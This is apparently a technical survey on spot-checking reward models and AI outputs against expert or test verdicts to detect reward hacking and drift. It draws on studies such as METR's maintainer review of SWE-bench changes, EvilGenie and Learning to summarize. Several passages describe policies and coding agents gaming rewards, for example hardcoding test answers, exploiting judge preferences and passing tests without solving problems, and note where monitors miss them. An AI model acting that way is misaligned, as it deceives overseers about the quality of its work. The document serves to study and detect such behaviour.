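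Across six runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately, found no hacking in three of the six runs. A medical answer that ends with a friendly invitation to ask more questions looks fine by itself, and the policy's new habit of adding the invitation shows only when the answer is compared with earlier ones.

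Checking only the first and last checkpoints fails in a different way, because it can show that the policy's behavior changed but not when. In one development run, an agent that checked little else correctly recognized the hacking but dated its onset to step 631, the final checkpoint, when the reference onset was step 116. A developer who trusted that date and restored a checkpoint from step 600 would get a policy that had been hacking for nearly 500 steps.

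A developer who knows what the shortcut looks like can find roughly when it began by repeated halving. In a 630-step run, the first check is at the middle, and each later check is at the middle of the half in which the shortcut appeared. Four checks narrow the onset to an interval of about 40 steps. Suppose the shortcut occurs in 5% of answers before the onset and 45% afterwards. If experts read 20 answers per check and treat four or more uses of the shortcut as a sign of hacking, each check is wrong less than 2% of the time, and four checks take 80 labels. Checks close to the onset are less reliable because the shortcut is then only partly established.

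Some shortcuts have no exact starting step. When the judge favored a particular layout, reasonable definitions put the start anywhere from step 301 to step 443, so a cautious developer would go back to before step 301. The shortcuts in these runs, such as certain words, closing phrases or self-praise, were easy to recognize once found, but dating a subtle decline in reasoning would require an expert to fully judge every sampled answer.

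### Updating the reward model during the run

A developer can use the trusted verdicts to refit the reward model instead of penalizing individual hacks. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps to write short Python programs. One run used a fixed reward model, and a second refitted that model every 25 steps using real test results for 10% of the policy's recent answers. A third run used the same schedule but took its labels from a language model judge, and a fourth trained directly on test results. The table shows average scores over the last 25 steps, with the true score based on running the tests.

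| Reward | Proxy score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.552 |
| Refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.241 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.131 |
| Test results for every answer | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0 |

Under the fixed reward model, the policy ended up writing very short, useless answers. Refitting the reward model on test results for a tenth of the answers achieved 86% of the true score reached with full testing. Each method was run only once. True scores fell from their peaks in all four runs, including from 0.687 to 0.460 in the run trained on test results, which had no proxy to exploit. Reward hacking therefore can't explain the whole decline in the other runs, and comparing final scores is safer than comparing each run with its own peak.

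Reddy M and Karmakar registered their success criteria before the runs. The refitted reward model met the criteria for true score and gap, but the planned drift alarm failed. The alarm measured the reward model's error on the newly tested answers, which was supposed to have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the gap. Over 15 refits, the correlation was 0.06.

This failure is weak evidence against spot checks. With 15 refits, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. The alarm also used the average *absolute* error, which may not change when the gap does. Suppose a reward model scores every answer 0.5 and half the answers are right. The average absolute error is 0.5 and the gap is zero. If the share of right answers falls to a quarter, the gap rises to 0.25 but the average absolute error stays at 0.5. A spot check that averages the signed errors would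 detect the change.

The paper's other registered failures are relevant to choosing which answers to label. On small artificial programs, labeling the answers that the reward model currently rated highest was about ten times as efficient as labeling random ones. This advantage disappeared on real Python code, where 240 labels on top-rated answers produced a reward model no better than 720 random labels did. Increasing the number of labels on top-rated answers to 720 didn't help. In another test, updating a language model judge with test results did not help it choose better programs. The original judge had already chosen a perfect program for 34 of the 40 problems, so it had little room to improve.

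### The best sample for measuring and the best sample for correcting

To change what the policy learns, a developer has to use the labels to find which answers the proxy overrates, because even a precise estimate of the average gap isn't enough to correct the reward. If the gap is 0.14, subtracting 0.14 from every score removes it, but every answer keeps the same advantage over the others in its group, so training continues as before. Reddy M and Karmakar found a related problem when they used test results to recalibrate a judge's scale. The judge's average error on new problems fell by 30%, but its overrating of the most overrated programs rose from 0.52 to 0.76, because the judge had been too strict on average and recalibration raised its scores.

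The two purposes can even require opposite samples. In *Audit the group, not the patch* (2026), Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman studied how to estimate the training signal that a full test suite would give. They used a fixed set of attempts by coding agents and did no training. As Li and colleagues describe it, their method favors groups with *more* passing answers because this makes the estimate less noisy.

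A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the passing answers in a group are either all genuine or all hacks, with the same odds in every group. A group with *k* passing answers then adds either 0 or *k* to the total number of hacks, and checking it takes *k* labels. The most precise estimate of that total comes from checking each group with probability proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, so a group with 12 passing answers should be about 3.5 times as likely to be checked as a group with one. For correcting the policy, however, a label in the group with one passing answer is worth nearly seven times as much as one in the group with 12.

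A developer who treated the fewest-passes checks as a random sample would have overestimated the share of hacks among passing answers by about 10 to 17 percentage points in the first five steps on LeetCode. Reweighting can't remove this bias because many groups had no chance of a check. If the policy later began hacking prompts on which most answers pass, these checks would probably miss it.

Choosing which outputs to audit based on past errors can also make measurement worse. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated audits of 4,000 records in which the true outcomes shifted but everything the auditor could see in advance stayed the same. With about 100 audits, sampling where past errors had been large gave a typical error of 0.066, versus 0.058 for uniform random sampling. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, versus 94% for uniform sampling. The loss is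 modest, but it occurs under the kind of hidden change that a drift check is meant to detect. For AI agents, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends randomized human audits as the default when there is a budget for them, because the estimate then depends on selection probabilities that the evaluator fixes in advance.

A developer who wants to both measure the gap and correct the reward should first set aside a random sample whose labels never affect the reward, then use the remaining labels for correction. The random sample can be small if the correction works well. For example, if hacks fell from 24% of outputs to almost none, 40 random labels before and 40 after would usually be enough to show the drop.

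### If the strong check is an expert

In all the training runs described here, the most trusted verdict came from a program that checked answers almost immediately. Li and colleagues used about 34 checks per training step under the fewest-passes rule, and each step took about three minutes. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need nearly three hours to check one step and more than 110 hours to check the 40-step run. The developer would have to pause training, hire many experts to work in parallel, or accept verdicts that arrive many steps later.

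When an expert's verdict arrives late, the policy may no longer write answers like the one judged, so the verdict is a poor basis for penalizing that answer. It can still help refit a reward model, which applies what it learns to new answers. A schedule like Reddy M and Karmakar's, which refits the reward model every 25 steps, therefore suits experts better than penalties within each step.

Expert mistakes would also matter more as the correction makes hacking rarer. Suppose experts misjudge 10% of the genuine answers they check and 10% of the hacks. About 7% of the penalties would fall on genuine answers when 60% of the checked answers are hacks, rising to about 92% when only 1% are hacks. These mistakes would do the most harm in the groups that the fewest-passes rule checks first, where a single passing answer may be the only correct solution to a hard problem. Wrongly penalizing that answer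 changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. A developer using experts would need to get a second opinion before penalizing an answer, or stop the penalties once hacking becomes rare.

The refitting experiment also gave worse results when the labels were less accurate. The language model judge's labels differed from the test results by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the final true score was 0.288 instead of 0.397. Experts may make fewer or different mistakes, so this is only a rough guide to how much human error would lower the score.

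Expert grades also may not be pass/fail. With graded scores, the closest equivalent to the fewest-passes rule would be to check answers that score far above the others in their group, a narrower version of a top-score audit. Li and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test whether hacking returns after 40 steps or what happens if the strong verifier is expensive or unreliable, and their models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters.

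They also warn that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the policy toward those blind spots. Once expert verdicts determine penalties, the policy is also training against the experts and can learn to write bad answers that they accept. If the same experts grade the random sample set aside for measurement, they will probably accept those answers there too.

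## Human re-grading of work that passed an automatic check

In most of the training experiments described so far, a program or a stronger model gave the trusted verdicts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used people instead in an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on roughly 47,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then optimized a series of policies against it. Each policy had a different penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policies ranged from lightly to heavily optimized. People then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' own writers.

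This design puts both scores on one scale. If a summary has reward *r* and the writer's own summary has reward $r_0$, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_0)}} .$$

A policy whose summaries score 2 points above the writers' should win about 88% of comparisons. If human graders prefer its summaries less often than that, the shortfall is a proxy–gold gap.

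Under light optimization, people liked the summaries better than before. With more optimization, the policies' win rates fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually a higher reward went with worse summaries. Summaries from one policy with a KL divergence of 250 still gave the rough gist of each post, but many repeated odd phrases such as "stubbornly postponees" and "pls halp". A reader would notice the problem after only a few summaries. The policies behind the paper's main results had KL divergences of only 14 and 18.

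People judged summaries from best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning to be similar in quality when the two methods had equal average rewards, even though their KL divergences differed. These human judgments further support spacing spot checks by gains in the proxy score.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether the raters' standards shifted. Most batches included some comparisons of an unchanged baseline model's summaries with the writers' own. A shift in standards should have changed the baseline's win rate, but it stayed constant within noise.

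Their data make one warning sign, a fall in agreement between the judge and people, harder to interpret. Their larger reward model agreed with people on 70% of comparisons when the summaries came from a model trained only on examples, and on 62% when they came from a model also trained with human feedback. But people's agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the summaries may simply have become harder to tell apart.

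### Code that passed its tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often working developers would accept code that had passed an automatic check. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of the problem and writes a change to fix it. The change passes if it satisfies tests that the model never sees.

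METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects supplied 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The main sample was the 265 changes that had passed the tests. METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject.

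The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They weren't told about the earlier merges, and they accepted only 68% of the changes. METR treated this as the rate good work could be expected to reach under its review conditions, and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

On average, the models' pass rate on the tests was 24.2 points higher than their scaled acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without scaling, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two figures imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%:

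$$58-23=35\text{ points},\qquad 58-\frac{23}{0.68}\approx 24\text{ points}.$$

The unscaled gap shows how often these maintainers rejected work that the tests accepted. It includes rejections based on personal taste or on standards that had changed since the original merge. The scaled gap estimates how much the tests overstate the quality of the models' work compared with human work that had already met the projects' standard.

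Scaling adds uncertainty that the standard error of 2.7 leaves out. The baseline comes from 47 human-written changes, so its true value could lie between 54% and 80%. Allowing for this raises the standard error to roughly 4.3, which gives a range of 16 to 33 points for the gap. Scaling also assumes that maintainers never accept a change that deserves rejection. If they wrongly accepted 10% of such changes, the scaled gap would be about 28 points.

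The gap also depends on what counts as acceptable work. Maintainers rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human-written changes were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted changes at that level as successes, the unscaled gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

### Whether the gap grew from model to model

The test pass rate rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate across successive models. The table gives the average gap and how much it widened per year of model releases, with standard errors in brackets.

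| Analysis | Average gap (points) | Widening per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled, all models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Unscaled, all models | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Scaled, only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Scaled, scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Scaled, Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Scaled, pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

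Every row shows a gap, but not every row shows it widening. The main estimate, that the gap widens by 9.6 points a year, is significant only at the 10% level, and METR calls it weak evidence.

The unscaled trend looks stronger partly because the reviewers were strict. Suppose the tests are always right, but maintainers accept only 68% of good changes. If the share of good changes rises from 40% to 60%, the unscaled gap rises from 13 percentage points to 19, although the tests are as accurate as before. Unlike a constant offset in the ratings, rejecting a fixed share of good work does not cancel out of a drift estimate. A developer whose policy is improving could therefore mistake the effect of strict reviewing for drift.

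A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, used the same acceptance rates to argue that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It predicted each model's rate from the others, and a flat line had a lower average squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129). Commenters objected that METR had mixed flagship models with cheaper ones. Five models are too few to settle whether acceptance rose. If it had stayed flat while the pass rate rose, the gap would have widened faster than METR estimated.

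### Why maintainers rejected the changes

METR sorted rejections by their main cause. Some rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style.

These causes need different fixes. If a change does not solve the problem, the tests missed a failure they were meant to catch and need better coverage. If the code works but is badly written, adding more tests of the same kind won't help, because they don't measure what the maintainer objected to.

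Claude 4 Opus had almost the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the reasons for rejection showed progress. On many problems where the older model failed the tests, the newer one's only fault was poor code quality. A spot check can detect such shifts if graders record their reasons as well as their verdicts.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each model had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers reviewed old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human-written changes. METR used only one benchmark and one agent setup. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may do better.

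### Blind review and ordinary approval

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that tidy code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers gave a lower rating if AI had written the change, and 21 gave a higher one. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true effect of authorship may be smaller. Even so, if METR's maintainers had known who wrote each change, that knowledge alone might have produced part of the gap METR found.

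METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed an automated grader to make up for the missing checks, but this may have made the maintainers more lenient. In a spot check, experts should not see the proxy score or which checkpoint an answer came from.

Approvals from everyday work are a poor substitute for blind review, because reviewers may approve a change only because it passed the automatic checks, and such an approval cannot show what the checks missed. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that developers merged 61.4% of 387 AI-written changes to build files, mostly right after the checks passed and without further edits. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of the changes, including many that introduced new code-quality warnings. The tasks in both papers differed from METR's, so the rates are not directly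 comparable.

### Looking at what the detectors did not flag

METR's maintainers reviewed every AI-written change that passed the tests. With more outputs, a developer has to choose which ones people read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used a two-stage design to look for cheating by coding agents. Three commercial agents were given 154 hard programming problems, in folders where they could read and edit some of the tests. A person reviewed each solution flagged by hidden tests, a check for edited files or any of five judge models. The researchers also spot-checked unflagged solutions.

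People reviewed 27 cases in all. They confirmed 12 instances of reward hacking in 308 solutions from two of the agents, Codex and Claude Code. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no confirmed hack. It may still have missed others, because a hack that escaped every detector would not have reached a reviewer. Gabor and colleagues therefore describe the confirmed rate as a lower bound.

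The spot check of unflagged solutions could turn that lower bound into a range, but only if the sample is random and its size is recorded. If a check of 40 random unflagged solutions from the two agents found no hacks, the rule of three implies there could still be up to about 20 missed hacks, more than the 12 confirmed.

Test results also didn't reliably show where the problems were. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed the visible and hidden tests without solving the general problem. In others, it copied answers to a few test cases into its code and still failed the visible tests.

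### Nine reward models and one starting policy

People can also judge a reward model by the policy it produces. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues trained nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward model. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model chose among them to create the training data for its copy. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three unmodified models.

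The starting model scored 1178. Five of the trained policies scored higher, with the best at 1216. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, so people saw no improvement after training against those reward models. These deficits are within the margin of error, so they don't show that training made the policies worse.

Even the best result, a lead of 38 points, is too small for a spot check to detect reliably. On the usual scale for such ratings, it means winning about 55% of comparisons. A sample of 200 side-by-side votes would detect that preference only about a third of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 660 votes.

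The experiment also tested which measurements of a reward model predict how good the trained policy will be. The best predictor was how often the reward model picked the response people preferred from a pair. How closely its ranking of whole chatbots matched the human ranking had almost no predictive value. One reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots on hard prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but it picked the preferred response in only 57% of pairs, and the policy trained on it was no better than the starting model. A proxy can therefore rank many models accurately by their average quality and still be poor at identifying which of one policy's answers to reinforce.

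Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the result better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. The finding therefore supports sampling categories separately, but it does not give a precise estimate of the benefit.

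### When the automatic check rejects good work

An automatic check can also fail work that experts would accept. METR had little data on this, because maintainers reviewed test-failing changes for only 27 problems. They found one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. At that rate, counting all failures as bad would understate the acceptance rate by less than 2 percentage points. But the true rate could be as high as 18%, which would make the error nearly 8 points. METR also did not choose these changes at random.

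OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a direct search for this kind of error. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

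OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, which is still above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated.

Flawed tests can also reward the wrong ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the model's reasoning included the name of a required setting, which it recalled from the software's release notes.

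A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers did not review the 445 unflagged tasks, so they could not say how many faults the filter had missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the full set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

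Errors in both directions can hide drift. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, had a judge model recheck solutions to 30 of the tasks. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Suppose these rates hold for a policy in training. If 20% of its solutions are correct, 22% pass, so the gap between the pass rate and the true rate is +2 points. If it improves until 60% are correct, only 49% pass, and the gap is −11. The gap has moved by 13 points even though the tests' error rates have not changed.

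Suppose the policy also learns to get 36% of its wrong solutions past the tests. The pass rate rises to 60% and the gap returns to zero, so a developer who tracked only the average gap would miss that the share of wrong solutions that pass had quadrupled. The developer should therefore separately record how often experts reject passing work and how often they accept failing work. This requires expert labels on both passing and failing outputs.

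### From finished models to a training run

None of these studies followed one policy through training with human labels at each checkpoint. Stiennon and colleagues came closest by optimizing policies against the same reward model to increasing strengths, but they trained each policy in a separate run with its own penalty. Their results show that human ratings can fall while the proxy rises, but not how many training steps a developer would have in which to notice the decline.

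METR's five models came from two companies and differed in size, training data and much else, so differences in their gaps cannot be attributed to optimization. A large gap in a finished model also doesn't show when the gap opened, because tests that ignore code quality would overstate the quality of a model's work even before any training against them. A developer who first consults experts at the end of a run and finds a gap of 24 points cannot tell how much of it training caused, so the first spot check should come before training begins.

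Comparisons of released models probably also leave out the worst cases of drift, because developers are likely to stop or repair a run whose outputs become obviously bad.

The studies indicate how large a human comparison has to be. Two checks of METR's size, each with about 265 expert reviews, would have 80% power to detect a change of about 9 points in the unscaled gap. A shift in the maintainers' acceptance of good work would be much harder to detect. With 47 new human-written controls at each check, the shift would have to be about 27 points for the developer to detect it with the same power.

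A better guard against changing standards is to mix saved outputs from an early checkpoint with current ones, have experts grade both in the same session, and base the drift estimate on the new grades.

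## Disagreement between raters as a limit on what can be detected

Sample-size formulas usually treat every expert verdict as correct. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which derives such formulas for clinical AI, describes human judgment as a pragmatic choice of gold standard and does not account for unreliable raters in its calculations. But experts often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed a dataset of physicians' grades for AI answers to medical questions and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Such disagreement can hide drift, but some of it is information that a developer should keep.

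### Agreement beyond chance

*Percent agreement*, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict, depends heavily on how often outputs pass. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept AI agents' work on freelance projects. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but even the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two raters who each accepted a random 2% of projects would agree 96% of the time, so the 94.4% alone does not show that the evaluators could recognize good work.

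*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters passed outputs at their usual rates but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In HealthBench, 77% of verdicts were positive, so chance agreement is $0.77^2+0.23^2$, or 65%. The observed agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of only about 0.37.

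*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle graded scales, missing ratings and more than two raters. Alpha can be low even when most raters agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about research papers, but alpha was 0.34. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) notes that alpha can fall below zero for rare categories.

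Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the raters. For one set of ratings of students' answers, *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.17, unanimous ratings 47% of the time, and an intraclass correlation of 0.66. The intraclass correlation is higher than alpha partly because it describes the reliability of the raters' average, not of a single rater.

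### Figures from recent expert evaluations

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared models' work with that of people in their own occupation, without being told which was which. The agreement measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and it does not correct for chance. Graders who answered at random would score 50% if they never called a tie and 56% if they used all three verdicts equally often.

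A single evaluation can also report two kinds of agreement. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and finance professionals wrote grading criteria for open-ended questions. Experts agreed 93.9% of the time that the criteria were valid, but they agreed much less when they used the criteria to grade answers. Agreement on grading is the relevant measure for a spot check.

Raters seem to agree more when the questions they answer are specific. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) found that business experts agreed more when using a checklist written for each question than when using a general rubric. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports very high agreement with rubrics specific to each task, but on only 50 steps of agents' work. Training raters does not guarantee high agreement, which remained moderate in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) after several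 rounds of calibration.

| Evaluation | What the experts judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | pairs of finished work products | agreement, with half credit for ties | 71% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | which of two agents' projects was better, or neither | percent agreement | 56.9% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | medical answers against one criterion, usually two physicians | cases without a split | 77.5% |
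| Akyürek and colleagues | legal and financial answers, two experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.59 |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | conversations testing conflict resolution and project management, two experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.45–0.64 |
| *ClawTrack* | steps of agents' work, three experts | kappa | 0.87 |
| Arnal and colleagues | long answers to business problems, two experts | correlation between scores | 0.29 (rubric), 0.52 (checklist) |

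Only the rows that use kappa are even roughly comparable, and those cover different tasks.

A judge model sometimes agrees with experts more than the experts agree with each other, but this doesn't make it a better grader. One reason, given in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), is that averaging two experts' ratings removes some of their individual quirks, so any rater tends to agree more with the average than with a single expert. In *EuroExec*, the judge also matched individual experts' rankings better than other experts did, but it exaggerated the differences between strong and weak models.

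### How rater error shrinks a real change

A rater's *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of bad outputs that the rater rejects, and *specificity* $c$ is the share of good outputs that the rater accepts. If a share $q$ of outputs are good, the rater accepts

$$cq+(1-s)(1-q)=(1-s)+(s+c-1)\,q .$$

Feng and colleagues use the same relationship for automatic judges. It implies that the measured change equals the change in $q$ multiplied by $s+c-1$. If raters are right about 85% of good outputs and 85% of bad ones, this factor is 0.7, so a fall from 55% to 45% good outputs appears as a fall from 53.5% to 46.5%, or 7 points instead of 10.

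The number of labels needed to detect a change grows with the inverse square of its size. Near a 50% pass rate, detecting a 10-point fall with 80% power takes about 390 labels per checkpoint with perfect raters. Raters who are right 85% of the time would measure the same fall as 7 points, and detecting that takes about 800. The gap is larger away from a 50% pass rate. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the 85% accurate raters need 2.4 times as many labels as perfect ones.

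Kappa gives a quick estimate of this cost. Suppose all raters have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently. If *V* is the variance of their verdicts, the expected kappa between two of them is

$$\kappa=\frac{(s+c-1)^2\,q(1-q)}{V},$$

and the number of labels needed rises by a factor of $1/\kappa$. The 85% raters would agree on 74.5% of outputs if half were good, giving a kappa of 0.49 and a factor of about 2. The kappa of 0.59 in *PRBench* would imply a factor of 1.7, and HealthBench's 0.37 a factor of 2.7. The true cost is higher if raters tend to make the same mistakes, because those mistakes raise kappa.

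Under the same assumptions, rater error also limits how many labels the proxy score can save in prediction-powered inference. Even a perfect proxy would have a squared correlation of only *κ* with the raters' verdicts, so at *κ* = 0.49 it could save at most 49% of the labels.

The developer can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed change by 0.7, but this widens the margin of error by the same proportion, so the developer needs just as many labels to detect the change. This correction, a version of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, also requires the raters' error rates, which are as hard to estimate from few labels as a flagger's error rates.

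### The floor for rare failures

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is dangerous, and raters catch every dangerous output but wrongly flag 2% of good ones. In 100,000 outputs, they would flag 100 dangerous ones and about 2,000 good ones. If the share of dangerous outputs doubled, the flag rate would rise only from 2.10% to 2.20%. Detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 340,000 labels per checkpoint, compared with 23,500 for perfect raters.

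Even that many labels would not be enough if the developer didn't know the false-flag rate. A rise in false flags from 2% to 2.1% looks the same as a doubling of real failures. If the developer measures the false-flag rate by having raters grade 1,000 outputs known to be good, the margin of error is about ±0.9 percentage points. This margin sets a *noise floor*, the smallest failure rate the developer can tell apart from rater error. The developer could not detect failure rates well below 0.9%, however many new outputs the raters read.

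Having a second expert review every flagged output lowers the floor on what can be detected, and it takes little work, since a sample of 200 has only about four outputs to re-read. If the second reviewer also wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, independently of the first, only 40 false flags remain in 100,000 outputs. But a good answer that looks wrong to one expert may look wrong to another. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, there are still 10 false flags for every real failure.

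Mazeika and colleagues faced the reverse problem, because successes were rare in their data. They took the majority verdict of three evaluators. When they estimated how much money the agents could save, they audited every project marked as a success.

### A second rater or a second output

Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between outputs in the average verdict that many raters would give, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance between raters judging the same output. With *n* outputs and *k* raters for each, the variance of the estimated pass rate is

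$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}\right).$$

For a fixed number of labels, the margin of error on the average gap is smallest when each output gets one rater. At a kappa of 0.49, having two raters label each of 100 outputs gives a margin of error about 22% wider than having one rater label each of 200. A developer tracking the average gap should therefore usually label another output rather than get a second label for the same one.

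The answer changes if outputs are expensive. Suppose producing an output and preparing it for review costs $c_o$, and each rating costs $c_r$. A second rater per output then gives more precision for the same money if

$$\frac{c_o}{c_r}>\frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

At a kappa of 0.49, getting a second rating of the same output is better than rating a new one only if an output costs at least about twice as much as a rating. A chatbot's answer never costs that much, but an agent's run that takes hours of computing might. Essay exams are similar, because every extra essay takes up the student's time. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that at least four prompts per task type were needed to reach the target reliability with one human rater, but only two with two raters.

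The number of people who share the grading matters more than these formulas suggest, because individual raters can be consistently strict or lenient. In HealthBench, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in single verdicts, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician accepts an answer. If one physician graded all 200 answers at a checkpoint, this variation would be larger than the error from other sources, which is about 3 points. If a different physician graded each of two checkpoints, the pass rates would typically differ by about 9 points even if the policy had not changed, which is as much as the drift in the medical example.

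Splitting the grading at each checkpoint among ten physicians would reduce that to about 3 points, and having the same physicians grade both checkpoints would largely remove it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that results look more significant than they are when the analysis ignores differences between raters.

### Adjudication and hidden repeats

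A second rater is more useful when the verdict on a particular output matters, as it does for a training label or a suspected serious failure. If two raters are each right 85% of the time and a third settles their disagreements, the final verdict is right about 94% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. This procedure takes 2.26 labels per output on average.

The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) fixes the definitions before sampling. Two experts then label 60 agent runs independently, without seeing which agent produced each run or how the automatic judge scored it. They quote the evidence for each label, and the adjudicated label becomes the reference for testing the judge. A developer should calculate agreement from the labels from before adjudication, since experts agree more after discussing a case.

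Automatic scores may help decide which items should get a second rater. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people agreed more with each other when AI ratings clearly separated two responses. However, Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict disagreement in HealthBench from features such as answer length and rubric wording. Their best model using such features scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

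Developers can measure how often raters agree with themselves by using hidden repeats, which are outputs that a rater grades again later without being told they are repeats. HealthBench contains none, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the disagreement between physicians came from individual physicians being inconsistent. They cite a pathology study in which doctors who reviewed the same borderline biopsies a second time repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. With 40 repeats and 90% self-agreement, the margin of error on the self-agreement rate is about ±9 points, so a developer would need to pool several spot checks for a precise estimate.

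### Carelessness, unclear rubrics and differences in values

Low self-agreement can be a sign of carelessness, especially on easy outputs. More time, better tools or different raters may fix it. On borderline outputs, even careful raters may change their minds.

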